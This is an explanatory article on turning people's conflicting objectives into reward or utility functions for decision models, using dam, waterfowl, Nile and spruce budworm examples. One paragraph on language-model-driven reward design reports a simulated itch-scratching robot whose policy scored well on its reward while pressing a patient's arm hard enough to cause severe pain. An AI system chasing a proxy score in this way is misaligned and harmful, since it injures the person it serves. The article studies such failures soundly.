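# Eliciting and formalising multi-objective human preferences as rewards for decision models

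## What a decision model is and where human values enter it

A decision model is a formal model that predicts the outcomes of actions and recommends the actions that score best. Public agencies and companies build such models for recurring choices, such as how many ducks hunters may shoot each autumn or how much water to release from a dam each month. People want several things from these choices, and their goals conflict. For example, holding water back for summer irrigation raises the risk of a flood. Before a model can recommend anything, somebody has to decide which outcomes matter, find out how much of one people would give up for more of another, and express those trade-offs as a score. Decision analysis, a field with roots in the economics of the 1940s, developed many of the methods for asking people about these trade-offs. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program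 learns from experience which actions earn a high score, supplies methods for acting on the resulting score.

### The parts of the model

Suppose a manager runs a dam on a river, with fish and farms downstream and a lake behind it that people use for boating. At the start of each month, the manager checks the amount of water in the lake, the time of year and the number of adult fish, which together make up the *state*. The manager then picks an *action*, here the amount of water to release. A month later the system is in a new state, which depends on the release and the rain. Nobody knows the rain in advance, so the model assigns a probability to each state that might follow. These are its *transition probabilities*. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, for instance "in April, if the lake is more than half full, release a third of the inflow". The *reward* is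 the score the model receives at each step.

Adding up the rewards over time gives the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With yearly steps and γ = 0.95, a payment that comes ten years after the first counts for about 60 per cent of its face value. Payments of $4 million a year for ever add up to $4 million ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $80 million, whereas the undiscounted sum would be infinite. The return is much the same quantity that utility theorists call a utility, and control engineers work with its negative, which they call a cost.

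A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ, a distribution μ over starting states, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the number of adult fish this year depends on how many hatched three years ago, the state must also include the number of young fish. Solving the process means finding a policy with the highest expected return. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the standard account, in which the reward is always a single number.

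The multi-objective version changes one part. As Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) define it in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the reward function returns a vector, with one entry for each of two or more objectives. An objective is something people want more or less of for its own sake. The value of a policy π is then a vector as well, and the formula is the old one applied entry by entry:

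V(π) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, when the manager follows π

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models the Nile basin this way. The state holds the water stored behind four dams and the month of the year. An action sets the share of water to release from each dam, once a month for 20 years, which makes 240 decisions. The reward has four entries: Egypt's irrigation shortfall, Sudan's irrigation shortfall, the reliability of the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and the electricity from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The three governments care about different entries, and their negotiations have stalled. Because the reward is a vector, the modellers did not have to settle that dispute themselves, as they would have with a single number.

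### Facts in one place, wants in another

The transition function and the starting distribution are claims about what will happen. Hydrologists and biologists can test them against records, and a flood that the model rated as nearly impossible is evidence against it. The reward function represents what people want, and measurements of the river can't show whether a thousand fish are worth more or less than a farmer's harvest. Treves, Paquet and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Transparency About Values and Assertions of Fact in Natural Resource Management*, where science describes nature and predicts the likely outcomes of actions, while values influence which actions or objectives a society chooses. *Using the R package popharvest to assess the sustainability of offtake* (2024), a guide to software for judging how many birds hunters can safely take, assigns prediction to scientists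 and value judgments to society or a decision-maker acting for it. It also warns that people in conservation confuse the two too often.

American duck hunting is a working example of the separation. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated the harvest since 1995 through a repeating cycle of monitoring, assessment and decision. The state is the abundance of waterfowl and the action is the annual quota. As counts come in, managers revise their population models, which supply the transition function, but a surprising count gives them no reason to change how much they value hunting.

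Facts and values are harder to separate in two parts of a decision model: the choice of what to record and the discount factor, γ. Chapman and colleagues report that, for a hydropower dam on the Tallapoosa River, modellers reduced a river with many species, boaters, dam revenue and seasonal temperatures to three states and four release regimes. That made the computation manageable, but a reward can only score what the model tracks, so simplifying the facts can leave out something people care about without anyone noticing. The discount factor sets how much the fish of the next decade count relative to the fish of this year. This is a question about values, yet Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners typically choose γ to give the learning algorithm a workable time horizon.

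Beliefs about facts can also enter the reward. Sutton and Barto tell designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them but lose the game. Designers often break this rule. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them rewarded some behaviour as a hint, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such a hint is a belief about how to drive well, and it may be false when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Because the belief is part of the reward, designers are unlikely to test it.

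### Three policies for one dam

Suppose the scientists have done their part perfectly, and the manager of the invented dam has three policies left to choose from. Each row shows what one policy yields every year.

| Policy | Adult fish (thousands) | Farm income ($ million a year) | Lake access (days a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 100 |
| Range considered | 0 to 100 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 200 |

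The yearly figures are constant, so discounting multiplies every entry in the table by the same factor (20 if γ is 0.95). This doesn't change how the entries compare, so the manager can use the table directly.

The manager can rule out some policies knowing only that people prefer more of each objective. A policy π *Pareto-dominates* another policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective (Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for all i) and strictly better on at least one (Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some i). Suppose a fourth policy, D, gives 45 thousand fish, $9 million and 80 days. B dominates D because it gives more fish, more income and the same lake access, so the manager can reject D without asking anyone how they weigh the objectives.

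The test removes none of the other three, because every comparison between them involves both a gain and a loss. A has 40 thousand more fish than B but brings farmers $6 million less. A has 70 thousand more fish than C, but $14 million less income and 20 fewer days on the lake. B has 30 thousand more fish than C, but $8 million less income and 20 fewer days. (The policies that remain after testing against all available alternatives form the Pareto front, which comes back later as a tool for choosing.) To choose among the three, the manager needs to know how much farm income people would give up for more fish. More research on the river would not help, since the numbers in the table are already assumed to be exact.

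### Tuning the score by hand

Many modellers never ask anyone that question. They assign points and penalties to events, run the model and look at the resulting policy, then change the points and run it again until the behaviour looks acceptable.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) includes a model of Lake Como in northern Italy whose reward is a weighted sum of five penalties, the usual form for this kind of work. One penalty grows with the gap between the water demanded and the water supplied, and another with any release beyond demand. A third adds a fixed penalty of 1 on any day the lake rises above the flood threshold, and a fourth does the same when the lake falls below a minimum level. The fifth punishes orders that the dam cannot physically carry out, which helps with training but does not represent anyone's preferences. Users set the coefficient for each term. If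 they set them all to 1, a day of flooding would be penalised exactly as much as a day on which supply fell short by one cubic metre per second. Presumably nobody holds that view, and the equivalence is only a result of the units.

Almost everyone who designs rewards uses trial and error. Knox and colleagues learned how the rewards in eight self-driving publications were designed, and all eight involved some form of it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The same team then gave 30 experts a toy problem, a small grid in which a simulated creature has to find food and water and avoid hunger for as long as possible. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. 68 per cent tuned their reward so closely to their own algorithm or settings that it did worse with others. More troubling, 53 per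 cent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they had in mind. They tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time, so a modest score collected at every step can outweigh the score for reaching the goal.

Language models now run the loop too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, reads the results and revises the reward. Most of the rewards it covers are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. One trained policy, for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation makes the loop faster, but someone still has to decide how much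 weight to give the patient's comfort.

Hayes and colleagues make five complaints against hand-tuning, and the dam example illustrates the first two. They call the process semi-blind because the designer looks at a handful of scores and stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one. Suppose an engineer scores each policy as farm income in millions of dollars plus c points per thousand fish, and leaves out lake access. At c = 0.1, C wins with 20 points, against 15 for B and 13 for A. The engineer finds 20 thousand fish too few and raises c in small steps. The recommendation stays at C until c passes 0.2, then switches to A, which has 90 thousand fish. No value of c selects B, so the engineer may never learn that B was an option. This is a limit of weighted sums that matters again later. Hayes and colleagues also cite a real case, the control of a wet clutch, which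 has to engage both quickly and smoothly. One team got acceptable results from a single reward, and a later team found better policies by trying several ways of combining the two aims.

Their second complaint is about who decides. An engineer who picks c has to guess what the people responsible want (for a large reservoir, a government) and how c will change the policy. The jump from C to A shows how poor the second guess can be. People who saw the whole table could at least argue in terms they understand, fish and income, instead of arguing about c.

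The third complaint, that a single score makes decisions hard to explain, is weaker than the others. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase. With a single score, the robot could explain only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. A designer can get much of this benefit while keeping a single score by reporting each term of the sum separately, as the Lake Como reward would allow.

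They add that some preferences, such as fairness between several groups, do not fit a sum of rewards at all. The section on rewards over time covers how far that limit reaches. People also change their minds. A model trained on one fixed score then needs retraining, whereas a manager who holds a set of policies can switch to another. How much this difference matters depends on how long retraining takes and how often preferences change.

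Hand-tuning a reward is defensible in one case, which Knox and colleagues accept. This is when watching a policy changes the designer's understanding of what the task requires, and the designer alters the reward only to match that new understanding. Townspeople who see policy C drawn up in full may discover that they care more about fish than they had thought. This is a reason to show people the consequences of a policy while asking them what they want, but the designer still has to ask.

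The following sections first cover how to choose the objectives and the measurements that stand for them. They then cover the formula that combines them, how to set its numbers by questioning people or learning from their choices, and the values that people refuse to trade. The next step is to turn the formula into a reward that works over time, or to replace it with a set of policies from which people choose directly. The remaining sections cover disagreement between people, a full case from Delaware Bay, and the checks on a finished reward.

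## Choosing the objectives and how to measure them

If the manager of the invented dam asks the townspeople what they want from it, they will probably mention more fish, colder water, good harvests, a fish ladder, fewer floods and summers on the lake. They want some of these for their own sake and others only because they lead to something else. The fish ladder is an action. The manager has to sort the list before measuring anything, because the model will optimise whatever ends up in the reward.

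### Ends and means

Decision analysts call something that people want for its own sake a *fundamental objective*, and something they want because it helps with another objective a *means objective*. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* gives the example of an endangered bird. Preventing its extinction is the fundamental objective, and raising its reproductive success is a means. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why an objective matters. At a dam, for example, colder water matters because fish survive better in it. If someone can only answer that fish matter in themselves, their survival is probably a fundamental objective. The questions could continue until the answer is "a good life", which is beyond a dam operator's control, so the road map recommends stopping at the broadest objective that the available actions directly influence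 and the decision-maker controls.

The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, point out that some people study to earn a higher salary and others because they enjoy knowing things. A modeller therefore has to ask people which of their objectives are means and which are ends.

This sorting is central to *value-focused thinking*, which the decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out in a 1992 book. Keeney advises people to work out what they want before they look for options, whereas they usually start from the options in front of them. The means are useful for finding options. A town that wants colder water for its fish, for example, may think of drawing water from deeper in the lake. Putting a means in the reward, though, repeats the mistake of rewarding a self-driving car for staying near the centre of the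 lane. The model will keep trading other objectives for colder water after the water is cold enough for the fish.

People often overlook important objectives when they list what they want. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in a decision they knew well, then showed them a master list of about 30 and asked which of those mattered. In one study, 62 students considered their choice of business school, which they had already made. They ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided, and 71 per cent had missed at least one of their own top five. Another 28 students, who were choosing a summer internship, had a week to draw up their lists and still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for those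 they had thought of.

People may tick things on a long list that they hardly care about, but the ratings suggest that this explains only part of the result, since a decoy objective about mentoring other employees averaged 2.9. A bigger limitation is that Bond and colleagues did not separate ends from means. Many items on the internship list, such as making networking contacts, are means for most people, so the studies do not show that people forget half of their ends. Later experiments in *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found two prompts that lengthened people's lists without lowering the quality. One gave people category names to think through, and the other challenged them with a direct warning that objectives were missing.

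Martin, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Setting conservation objectives with value-focused thinking*, tried the approach on 12 planning teams at a global conservation organisation. The teams drew out each member's values, specified objectives from them, organised the objectives, arranged them into a structure and checked the quality of the result. Individual members could name only some of the objectives their team finally adopted. They also had trouble telling means from ends and, contrary to the theory behind the method, found the two equally hard to identify. New and experienced teams both applied the method effectively. *Creating conservation strategies with value-focused thinking* (Martin, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial with six teams, in which some participants arrived with a premature sense that everyone already understood the important values. Participants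 were more satisfied with their objectives than with the strategies they built on them. Both studies rely on comparing lists and on participants' ratings, so they don't show whether the method leads to better conservation.

### From an objective to a number

Each end then needs an attribute, the measured quantity that stands for it. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes three types. A *natural attribute* is in general use and measures the objective itself, such as dollars for farm income. A *constructed attribute* is a scale that people build for one decision because no natural one exists. The town could rate community life at the lake from 0 to 4, with a written description of a typical summer at each level. A *proxy attribute* is easier to measure than the objective and roughly correlated with it. Days of lake access are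 a proxy for people's enjoyment of the lake, but a model that scores only the number of days counts a day in November the same as a day in July, even if people enjoy the lake more in July.

Keeney and Gregory name five properties that an attribute should have. The failures in the table all come from the dam.

| Property | What it requires | A failure at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Each level describes a definite outcome | Flood risk rated "high" or "low", with no agreed meaning |
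| Comprehensive | The scale covers every possible outcome, and its implicit value judgments are reasonable | Total farm income, if people also care whether small farms survive |
| Direct | It measures what people care about | Days of access, when people care about enjoyment |
| Operational | Staff can get the figures, and people can state trade-offs with them | A monthly count of every fish in the river |
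| Understandable | People know what a given level means | Dissolved oxygen in milligrams per litre |

Choosing an attribute therefore involves value judgments too. If the town measures biodiversity by counting species, it treats losing a common carp and losing a rare sturgeon as equal. Bocchi (2024), in *Metrics in biodiversity conservation and the value-free ideal*, argues that the traditional metrics of conservation science, which many people regard as neutral, depend on judgments of this kind.

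The set of attributes should also cover every end that the decision affects and count each one only once. Staff should be able to measure every attribute, the people stating trade-offs should understand them all, and the model should be able to predict how each responds to the available actions.

Counting the same thing twice is easy and can change the recommendation. If we rescale the dam's three attributes so that each range runs from 0 to 1, and people care equally about the full range of each, a policy's score is the average of its three entries. Suppose a biologist then adds the number of young fish, which rises and falls with the number of adults and so receives the same scores.

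| Policy | Adult fish | Farm income | Lake access | Average of three | Average with young fish added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.450 |

C ranks first when the score has three attributes and last when it has four. The fourth attribute raises the share of the score given to fish from a third to half, although nobody cares more about fish than before. The manager can test for duplication by asking whether anyone would still care about young fish if the number of adults stayed the same in every future year. If nobody would, young fish matter only as a means and should be removed from the score. Two attributes that move together can both belong if people value each for its own sake, as they might value both the anglers' catch and the survival of the species.

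### The spruce budworm study

Bell's *Defining and Quantifying Goals for Measuring the State of an Ecosystem* (1974) describes a real attempt to choose and measure objectives, including its mistakes. The spruce budworm is an insect that strips and kills trees in New Brunswick, Canada. The forests there had been sprayed with DDT for twenty years, and stopping would have set off a large outbreak. Ecologists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria were building a model to find a better policy, and they met Canadian forestry experts to agree on its objective. The group was choosing four coefficients for a weighted sum of budworm egg density, stress on the trees, and the shares of old and young trees. Bell, a decision analyst, doubted that their way of choosing was accurate. He also noticed that the experts talked only about the logging industry's money, although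 he had expected wildlife and scenery to matter in an ecology project.

Bell asked five participants to rank 27 states of the forest and give each a value from 0 to 100, then fitted a formula to each person's values. The two forestry experts' formulas came close to the coefficients from the meeting. The three ecologists' formulas differed from those and from each other. When Bell asked why, the ecologists decided that the ranking exercise made no sense, because each state described the whole forest as uniform, and a uniform forest of 15,000 square miles would be equally terrible in all 27 versions.

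The ecologist C. S. Holling then described seven typical conditions of a patch of forest, such as "mid-outbreak" and "budworm extinct", and the team drew up 20 mixes of them, which four ecologists ranked. Bell compared their rankings with the one implied by the model's timber objective, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The four correlations were −0.34, −0.46, −0.52 and −0.80, so maximising timber would have tended to move the forest away from what the ecologists wanted. The rankings differed partly because the forestry experts had considered only the immediate future, while the ecologists had considered the long term.

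The ecologists also disagreed among themselves, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.80. The two who agreed most, Holling and William Clark, had reasoned differently. Holling added up a value for the share of forest in each condition, and he ranked the mix with no budworm last. Clark wanted 5 to 10 per cent of the forest in outbreak and the rest predictable. In discussion, the group arrived at an aim that nobody had stated before, which was to keep every stage of the outbreak cycle present somewhere in the forest at all times, instead of letting the whole forest go through them together.

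Bell next made Clark the decision-maker and asked which statistics he would need to choose between two forests. Clark cared about this year's budworm count because it helped him predict what would happen to the trees. But that also depended on how people would manage the forest, and the model was supposed to find the best way to manage it. If someone invented a device that prevented all outbreaks, a forest full of budworm would no longer look bad. The reasoning was therefore circular, because the value of a state depends on the policy people expect to be used afterwards, and the best policy depends on those values. In the terms of the previous section, the experts had been judging the return, which includes everything still to come, when the model needed a reward for a single year. Adding up such judgments year after year counts the same future loss many times.

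Bell avoided this problem by showing Clark complete histories of the forest, each decades long, and having him judge each one as a whole. Clark no longer had to predict anything, so he didn't need to know the budworm count. Bell later guessed that it would have worked better to keep asking about present states, but update the decision-maker's picture of the future as the model found better policies.

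Clark's first list had twelve yearly indicators: profit, logging costs, spraying costs, the amount of harvestable wood, the share harvested, the diversity of the forest, its old, defoliated, dead and logged portions, unemployment, and the insecticide dose. Bell persuaded him to drop harvestable wood, the share harvested, spraying costs and the insecticide dose because serious trouble with any of them would eventually show up in the remaining indicators. Logging costs were also dropped, since profit and unemployment roughly determined them. Bell's argument is reasonable for wood but weak for insecticide, because DDT could harm birds or people without affecting profits, jobs or the look of the forest.

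Five of the remaining indicators concerned scenery and recreation, and Clark merged them into a constructed attribute. He graded each as good, medium or bad (defoliation below 15 per cent was good, above 45 per cent bad) and gave a region the worst of its grades. He then combined this with the Forestry Commission's rating of how suitable the region was for visitors. Bell wanted a continuous formula, but Clark objected that its numbers would mean nothing concrete to him. The grades were easier to understand but less precise, since defoliation could rise from 16 to 44 per cent without lowering a model's score. The forest had 265 regions, so the numbers of good and bad ones determined the number of medium ones, which needed no separate attribute. That left four attributes a year: profit, unemployment, and the numbers of good and bad regions.

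To turn Clark's rankings into a formula, Bell used linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Take two attributes, x and y, and approximate the value of an outcome by

V(x, y) = ax + by + cxy + dx² + ey²

If Clark prefers (2, 5) to (3, 0), then V(2, 5) must be larger than V(3, 0), which means

−a + 5b + 10c − 5d + 25e > 0

The formula has squares in it, but the attribute levels are known numbers and the only unknowns are the five coefficients, so the constraint is linear. Each further preference adds another constraint. Usually many formulas satisfy them all. Suppose Clark also prefers (3, −7) to (1, 1) and (0, 2) to (−1, 2). Then xy + y² fits, and so does x + y². A new preference for (3, 2) over (0, 3) rules out x + y², which gives 7 against 9, but not xy + y², which gives 10 against 9. To choose among the formulas that fit, Bell made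 the smallest gap, s, as large as possible:

maximise s, subject to V(preferred) − V(rejected) ≥ s for every pair and |a| + |b| + |c| + |d| + |e| = 100

Without the last condition, doubling every coefficient would double the gaps. If the best s is above zero, the formula reproduces every stated preference. Otherwise the analyst asks again about doubtful answers or tries a more flexible formula.

Clark's ranking of profit and unemployment did not depend on recreation, or the reverse, so Bell could fit the two pairs separately and combine them afterwards. Bell (1975), in *A Decision Analysis of Objectives for a Forest Pest Problem*, gives a revised formula for the first pair, where Q is profit averaged over three years and U is the percentage unemployed:

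X = 84.16Q + 2.26QU − 3.11Q² − 10.45U²

This formula puts all 11 outcomes in the same order as Clark did, but it contains a serious error. At full employment, the score peaks at a profit of about 13.5, and a profit of 30 scores −274, which is worse than no profit. Clark's list included no outcome with both high profit and full employment, so the data didn't rule out this error. Bell found a similar fault in the recreation formula and added three comparisons to correct it. These faults matter because an optimising model searches the whole range for high scores, including outcomes that the questions didn't cover.

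Bell called the work "downright crude", and much of it remained unfinished in 1974. Clark was supposed to rank about a dozen fifty-year histories, first from the chosen statistics and then from the complete simulator output, to check whether the statistics left out anything he cared about. The institute's computer kept failing, time ran out, and Clark returned to Canada in July. Bell also had no defensible way to weigh one year against another, a problem discussed in the section on rewards over time. The two men resumed work in the summer of 1975 and extended it to uncertain outcomes. Bell thought the exercise would have been worthwhile even if they had thrown the numbers away, because it made the ecologists state what they wanted. He also noticed that Clark traded off only a few attributes and checked that the others stayed within a normal range. A model can do the same by maximising value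 over the important attributes and setting limits on the rest.

### What the model leaves out

Wildlife was one of the concerns that prompted Bell's study, but it is not among the final four attributes. The forest model would have made it hard to include. In *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management*, Holling, Dantzig and colleagues (1975) first specified an ideal version with 107 variables for each of the 265 regions, or 28,355 in all. They then cut these to four per region: tree density, foliage, budworm density and weather. The budworm's natural enemies, which include insect-eating birds, appeared only as an effect in the equations. This was a sensible way to predict outbreaks, but the model had no bird count to use in a reward.

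As on the Tallapoosa River, the reward can depend only on what the model tracks. If two forests match on the tracked variables, the same action gets the same reward in both, even if one is full of birds and the other has none. No choice of weights can change this, and a policy that kills the birds for a slightly higher profit will get a higher reward than one that spares them. Plans are also limited to the actions in the model, so a model of the dam that can only vary monthly releases can't produce a plan that includes a fish ladder.

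Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, treat these choices as a form of power. Whoever writes the reward can favour one group's interests, and whoever decides what kinds of reward are possible controls the agenda. They call the power to choose the states, actions and transition function "world-making", because people may come to mistake the model for reality and argue only within its terms. In their example, a program sets fishing quotas from the size of one fish stock, and its reward is the catch. If the state also described the rest of the ecosystem, or if the actions included closing some waters for part of the year, the program would learn a different policy, with different results for fishing communities.

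They accept that people who draw up environmental policy already hold this power. They worry that reinforcement learning passes some of it to developers, including technology companies, whose trained policies are harder to question than a simple model. This was a prediction, since such systems were mostly proposals in environmental policy when they wrote. Among other remedies, they recommend consulting affected communities when defining the problem, and publishing the code with a record of how developers tuned it. *Costs in conservation* also advises planners to consider a wider range of people when they define a problem. Even a small change in how a problem is defined can matter. Wong and Blumstein, in *Explicit value trade-offs in conservation*, show that management decisions can depend on whether animal welfare counts, for which species and over what period.

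Modellers can reply that they can't include an objective just because people want it. *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* explains that planners need a model of how each action contributes to the objectives. If nobody can forecast how a release of water affects mussels, the mussel term either has the same value for every action, and so doesn't affect the choice, or is a guess. The managers of the Delaware Bay crab harvest have faced this difficulty when asked to include wider ecosystem terms.

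The reply is right about the calculation, but it does not settle who should choose what to monitor. Data on mussels are often missing because nobody thought mussels were worth counting. Limited computing power is also less of an excuse than it was in 1974. Chapman and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper on adaptive management that reinforcement learning can handle much larger sets of states and actions than older methods, though somebody still has to define those states and actions. When a forecast really is impossible, the manager can use a proxy, set a cautious limit on the action, or report the missing objective next to the recommendation so that people can overrule it.

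Holling and colleagues used another safeguard. They expected the public to have unstated objectives, so they developed policies for several quite different aims, from maximum profit to a forest in which budworm outbreaks continued in scattered patches. They proposed running each policy through the full simulator and checking a wide range of indicators for signs that the policy was drifting from broader social and environmental goals. This could reveal harm that the optimiser's simple objective had missed, but only to things the simulator tracked, which did not include bird numbers either.

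## Combining several objectives into one utility function

Bell fitted a flexible formula to Clark's rankings, but the formula failed on cases that Clark's answers didn't cover. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, sets out a safer method. The analyst first asks a few questions about the pattern of a person's preferences. If the answers meet certain conditions, a theorem determines the form of the utility function, and the analyst only has to find a few constants and a value curve for each attribute.

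### Sure outcomes and gambles

Suppose one plan for a stream is certain to kill half the fish, and another has an even chance of killing all of them or none. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, expects most people to prefer the certain loss. A formula that scores each plan by the average number of fish lost cannot represent this preference, because the average is the same for both plans.

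A formula that ranks only sure outcomes just has to put them in the right order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for policies A, B and C work as well as scores of 100, 10 and 1. For gambles, the sizes of the scores also matter, because the model averages them using the probabilities. An even chance of A or C averages 2 on the first scale, which ties with B, but 50.5 on the second, far above B's 10. The scores therefore have to be sized so that their averages match the gambles people would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such scores exist for anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few axioms of consistency. Many analysts call a formula that ranks only sure outcomes a *value function* and one that also ranks gambles a *utility function*. A dam manager needs a utility function because future rainfall is uncertain.

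### When scores can be added

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

The value curves u₁, u₂ and so on each run from 0 at the worst level considered to 1 at the best, and the weights k₁, k₂ and so on add up to 1.

When outcomes are certain and there are three or more attributes, this form requires *mutual preferential independence*, which means that the way a person trades some attributes against each other must not depend on the fixed levels of the rest (Smith and Dyer, 2021, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*). At the dam, an analyst could ask someone how much farm income they would give up for 10,000 more fish when the lake is open 80 days a year, then ask again with the lake open 20 days. If the answer changes, the condition fails.

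Preferential independence failed in a study of salmon fishing on the Skeena River in British Columbia, which Keeney (1976) describes in *A Utility Function for Examining Policy Affecting Salmon in the Skeena River*. Ray Hilborn, who was modelling the river's salmon, answered the preference questions as he thought the net fishermen would. He expected them to give up more income to avoid crowded waters in a year with many fishing days than in a year with few, so the trade-off between income and crowding depended on the number of fishing days. Keeney and Hilborn dropped crowding because a preliminary analysis suggested it would hardly affect the evaluation of policies.

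With only two attributes, there is no third one to vary, so the condition is replaced by one called *corresponding trade-offs*. Suppose that when fish and income are both low, someone would pay $1 million for 5 thousand more fish. When income is high and fish are low, they would pay $2 million for the same increase. When income is low and fish are plentiful, they would pay $1 million only for 15 thousand more fish. If the scores for fish and income add, then when both are high they must be willing to pay exactly $2 million for 15 thousand more fish.

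These conditions guarantee that adding some set of curves will rank options correctly, but not that people will draw those curves. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its health quality, the square root of its length and a factor for consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so an additive formula exists. Asked which health quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, but the halfway point on the logarithmic curve that the sum requires is about 0.45. An analyst who adds up curves based on the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order.

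The trouble arises because this person values better health more when life is longer. The analyst can safely draw each curve separately only if the attributes also satisfy *difference independence*, which means that the value of an improvement in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. To test this, the analyst can ask whether going from 20,000 to 50,000 fish is as big an improvement when farms are poor as when they are rich. Smith and Dyer find that practitioners often skip this check. One model for the US Air Force had 134 attributes, and its teams agreed on the shape of each curve without any mention of the assumption.

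### Scoring the three policies

Suppose one resident of the town passes these checks and gives weights of 0.5 to fish, 0.3 to farm income and 0.2 to lake access. (The next section covers how to obtain such numbers.) With straight value curves, policy A scores

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59

B scores 0.48 and C scores 0.47, so the model recommends A.

If the curve for fish is a straight line, every extra thousand fish adds the same value. Suppose the resident learns that a population below about 40 thousand is in danger of collapse, and redraws the curve to give 0 for no fish, 0.1 for 20 thousand, 0.9 for 50 thousand and 1 for 100 thousand, with these points joined by straight lines. The weights and the other two curves don't change. Curves made of straight pieces are still common, for example in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference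 information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026).

| Policy | Fish score, straight curve | Total | Fish score, bent curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

B now scores highest because it keeps the fish out of danger, and the further 40 thousand fish that A provides add little. With straight curves, no set of weights could have put B first, because the average of A and C (55 thousand fish, $11 million and 90 days) is better than B on every attribute. The engineer who tuned the points per fish by hand needed to change the shape of the curve instead.

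The result depends on where the resident places the bend. If 50 thousand fish scored less than 0.775 and the rest of the curve were drawn the same way, A would win again.

If the transition function already predicts that a small population will collapse, a curve like this counts the same loss twice, as the budworm experts' judgments would have done. In that case, the curve's bend should reflect only what people dislike about having a small population that year. The table leaves out collapse, so here the curve has to reflect both that dislike and the risk of collapse.

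### What a weight means

A weight of 0.5 on fish means that the resident values going from no fish to 100 thousand as much as going from the worst to the best level of both income and access, whose weights add up to 0.5. It does not mean that fish make up half of what matters to the resident, because weights compare the value of moving across particular ranges and have no meaning until someone fixes those ranges.

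Suppose the analyst widens the range for fish to 0–200 thousand but keeps the same weights. With straight curves, A's fish score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the totals become 0.365 for A, 0.355 for B and 0.42 for C. The recommendation changes to C, although the river and the resident's wishes are the same as before. To keep the old rate of exchange, the analyst has to double the weight on fish and then rescale all three weights to add up to 1. This gives weights of about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 and puts A first again.

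For the same reason, an attribute that someone cares about deeply may deserve a small weight. If every policy left between 49,000 and 51,000 fish, the difference would matter little, even to a person who would give up almost anything to prevent extinction. Asking people to rate how important fish are, without giving a range, therefore can't determine the weight.

Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, compare this kind of trade-off to measuring length. In their example, a consultant choosing an office would accept a commute five minutes longer if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 per cent. Starting from 78 per cent, the consultant would want 88 per cent for the same five minutes. The increases of 8 and 10 percentage points are therefore equal in value. The five minutes of commuting serve as a measuring rod, and repeating the step traces out the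 value curve for the share of clients nearby.

### Good and bad luck together

For gambles, adding the scores requires a stronger condition, *additive independence*. This means that a person's choice between gambles depends only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, not on how the attributes occur together.

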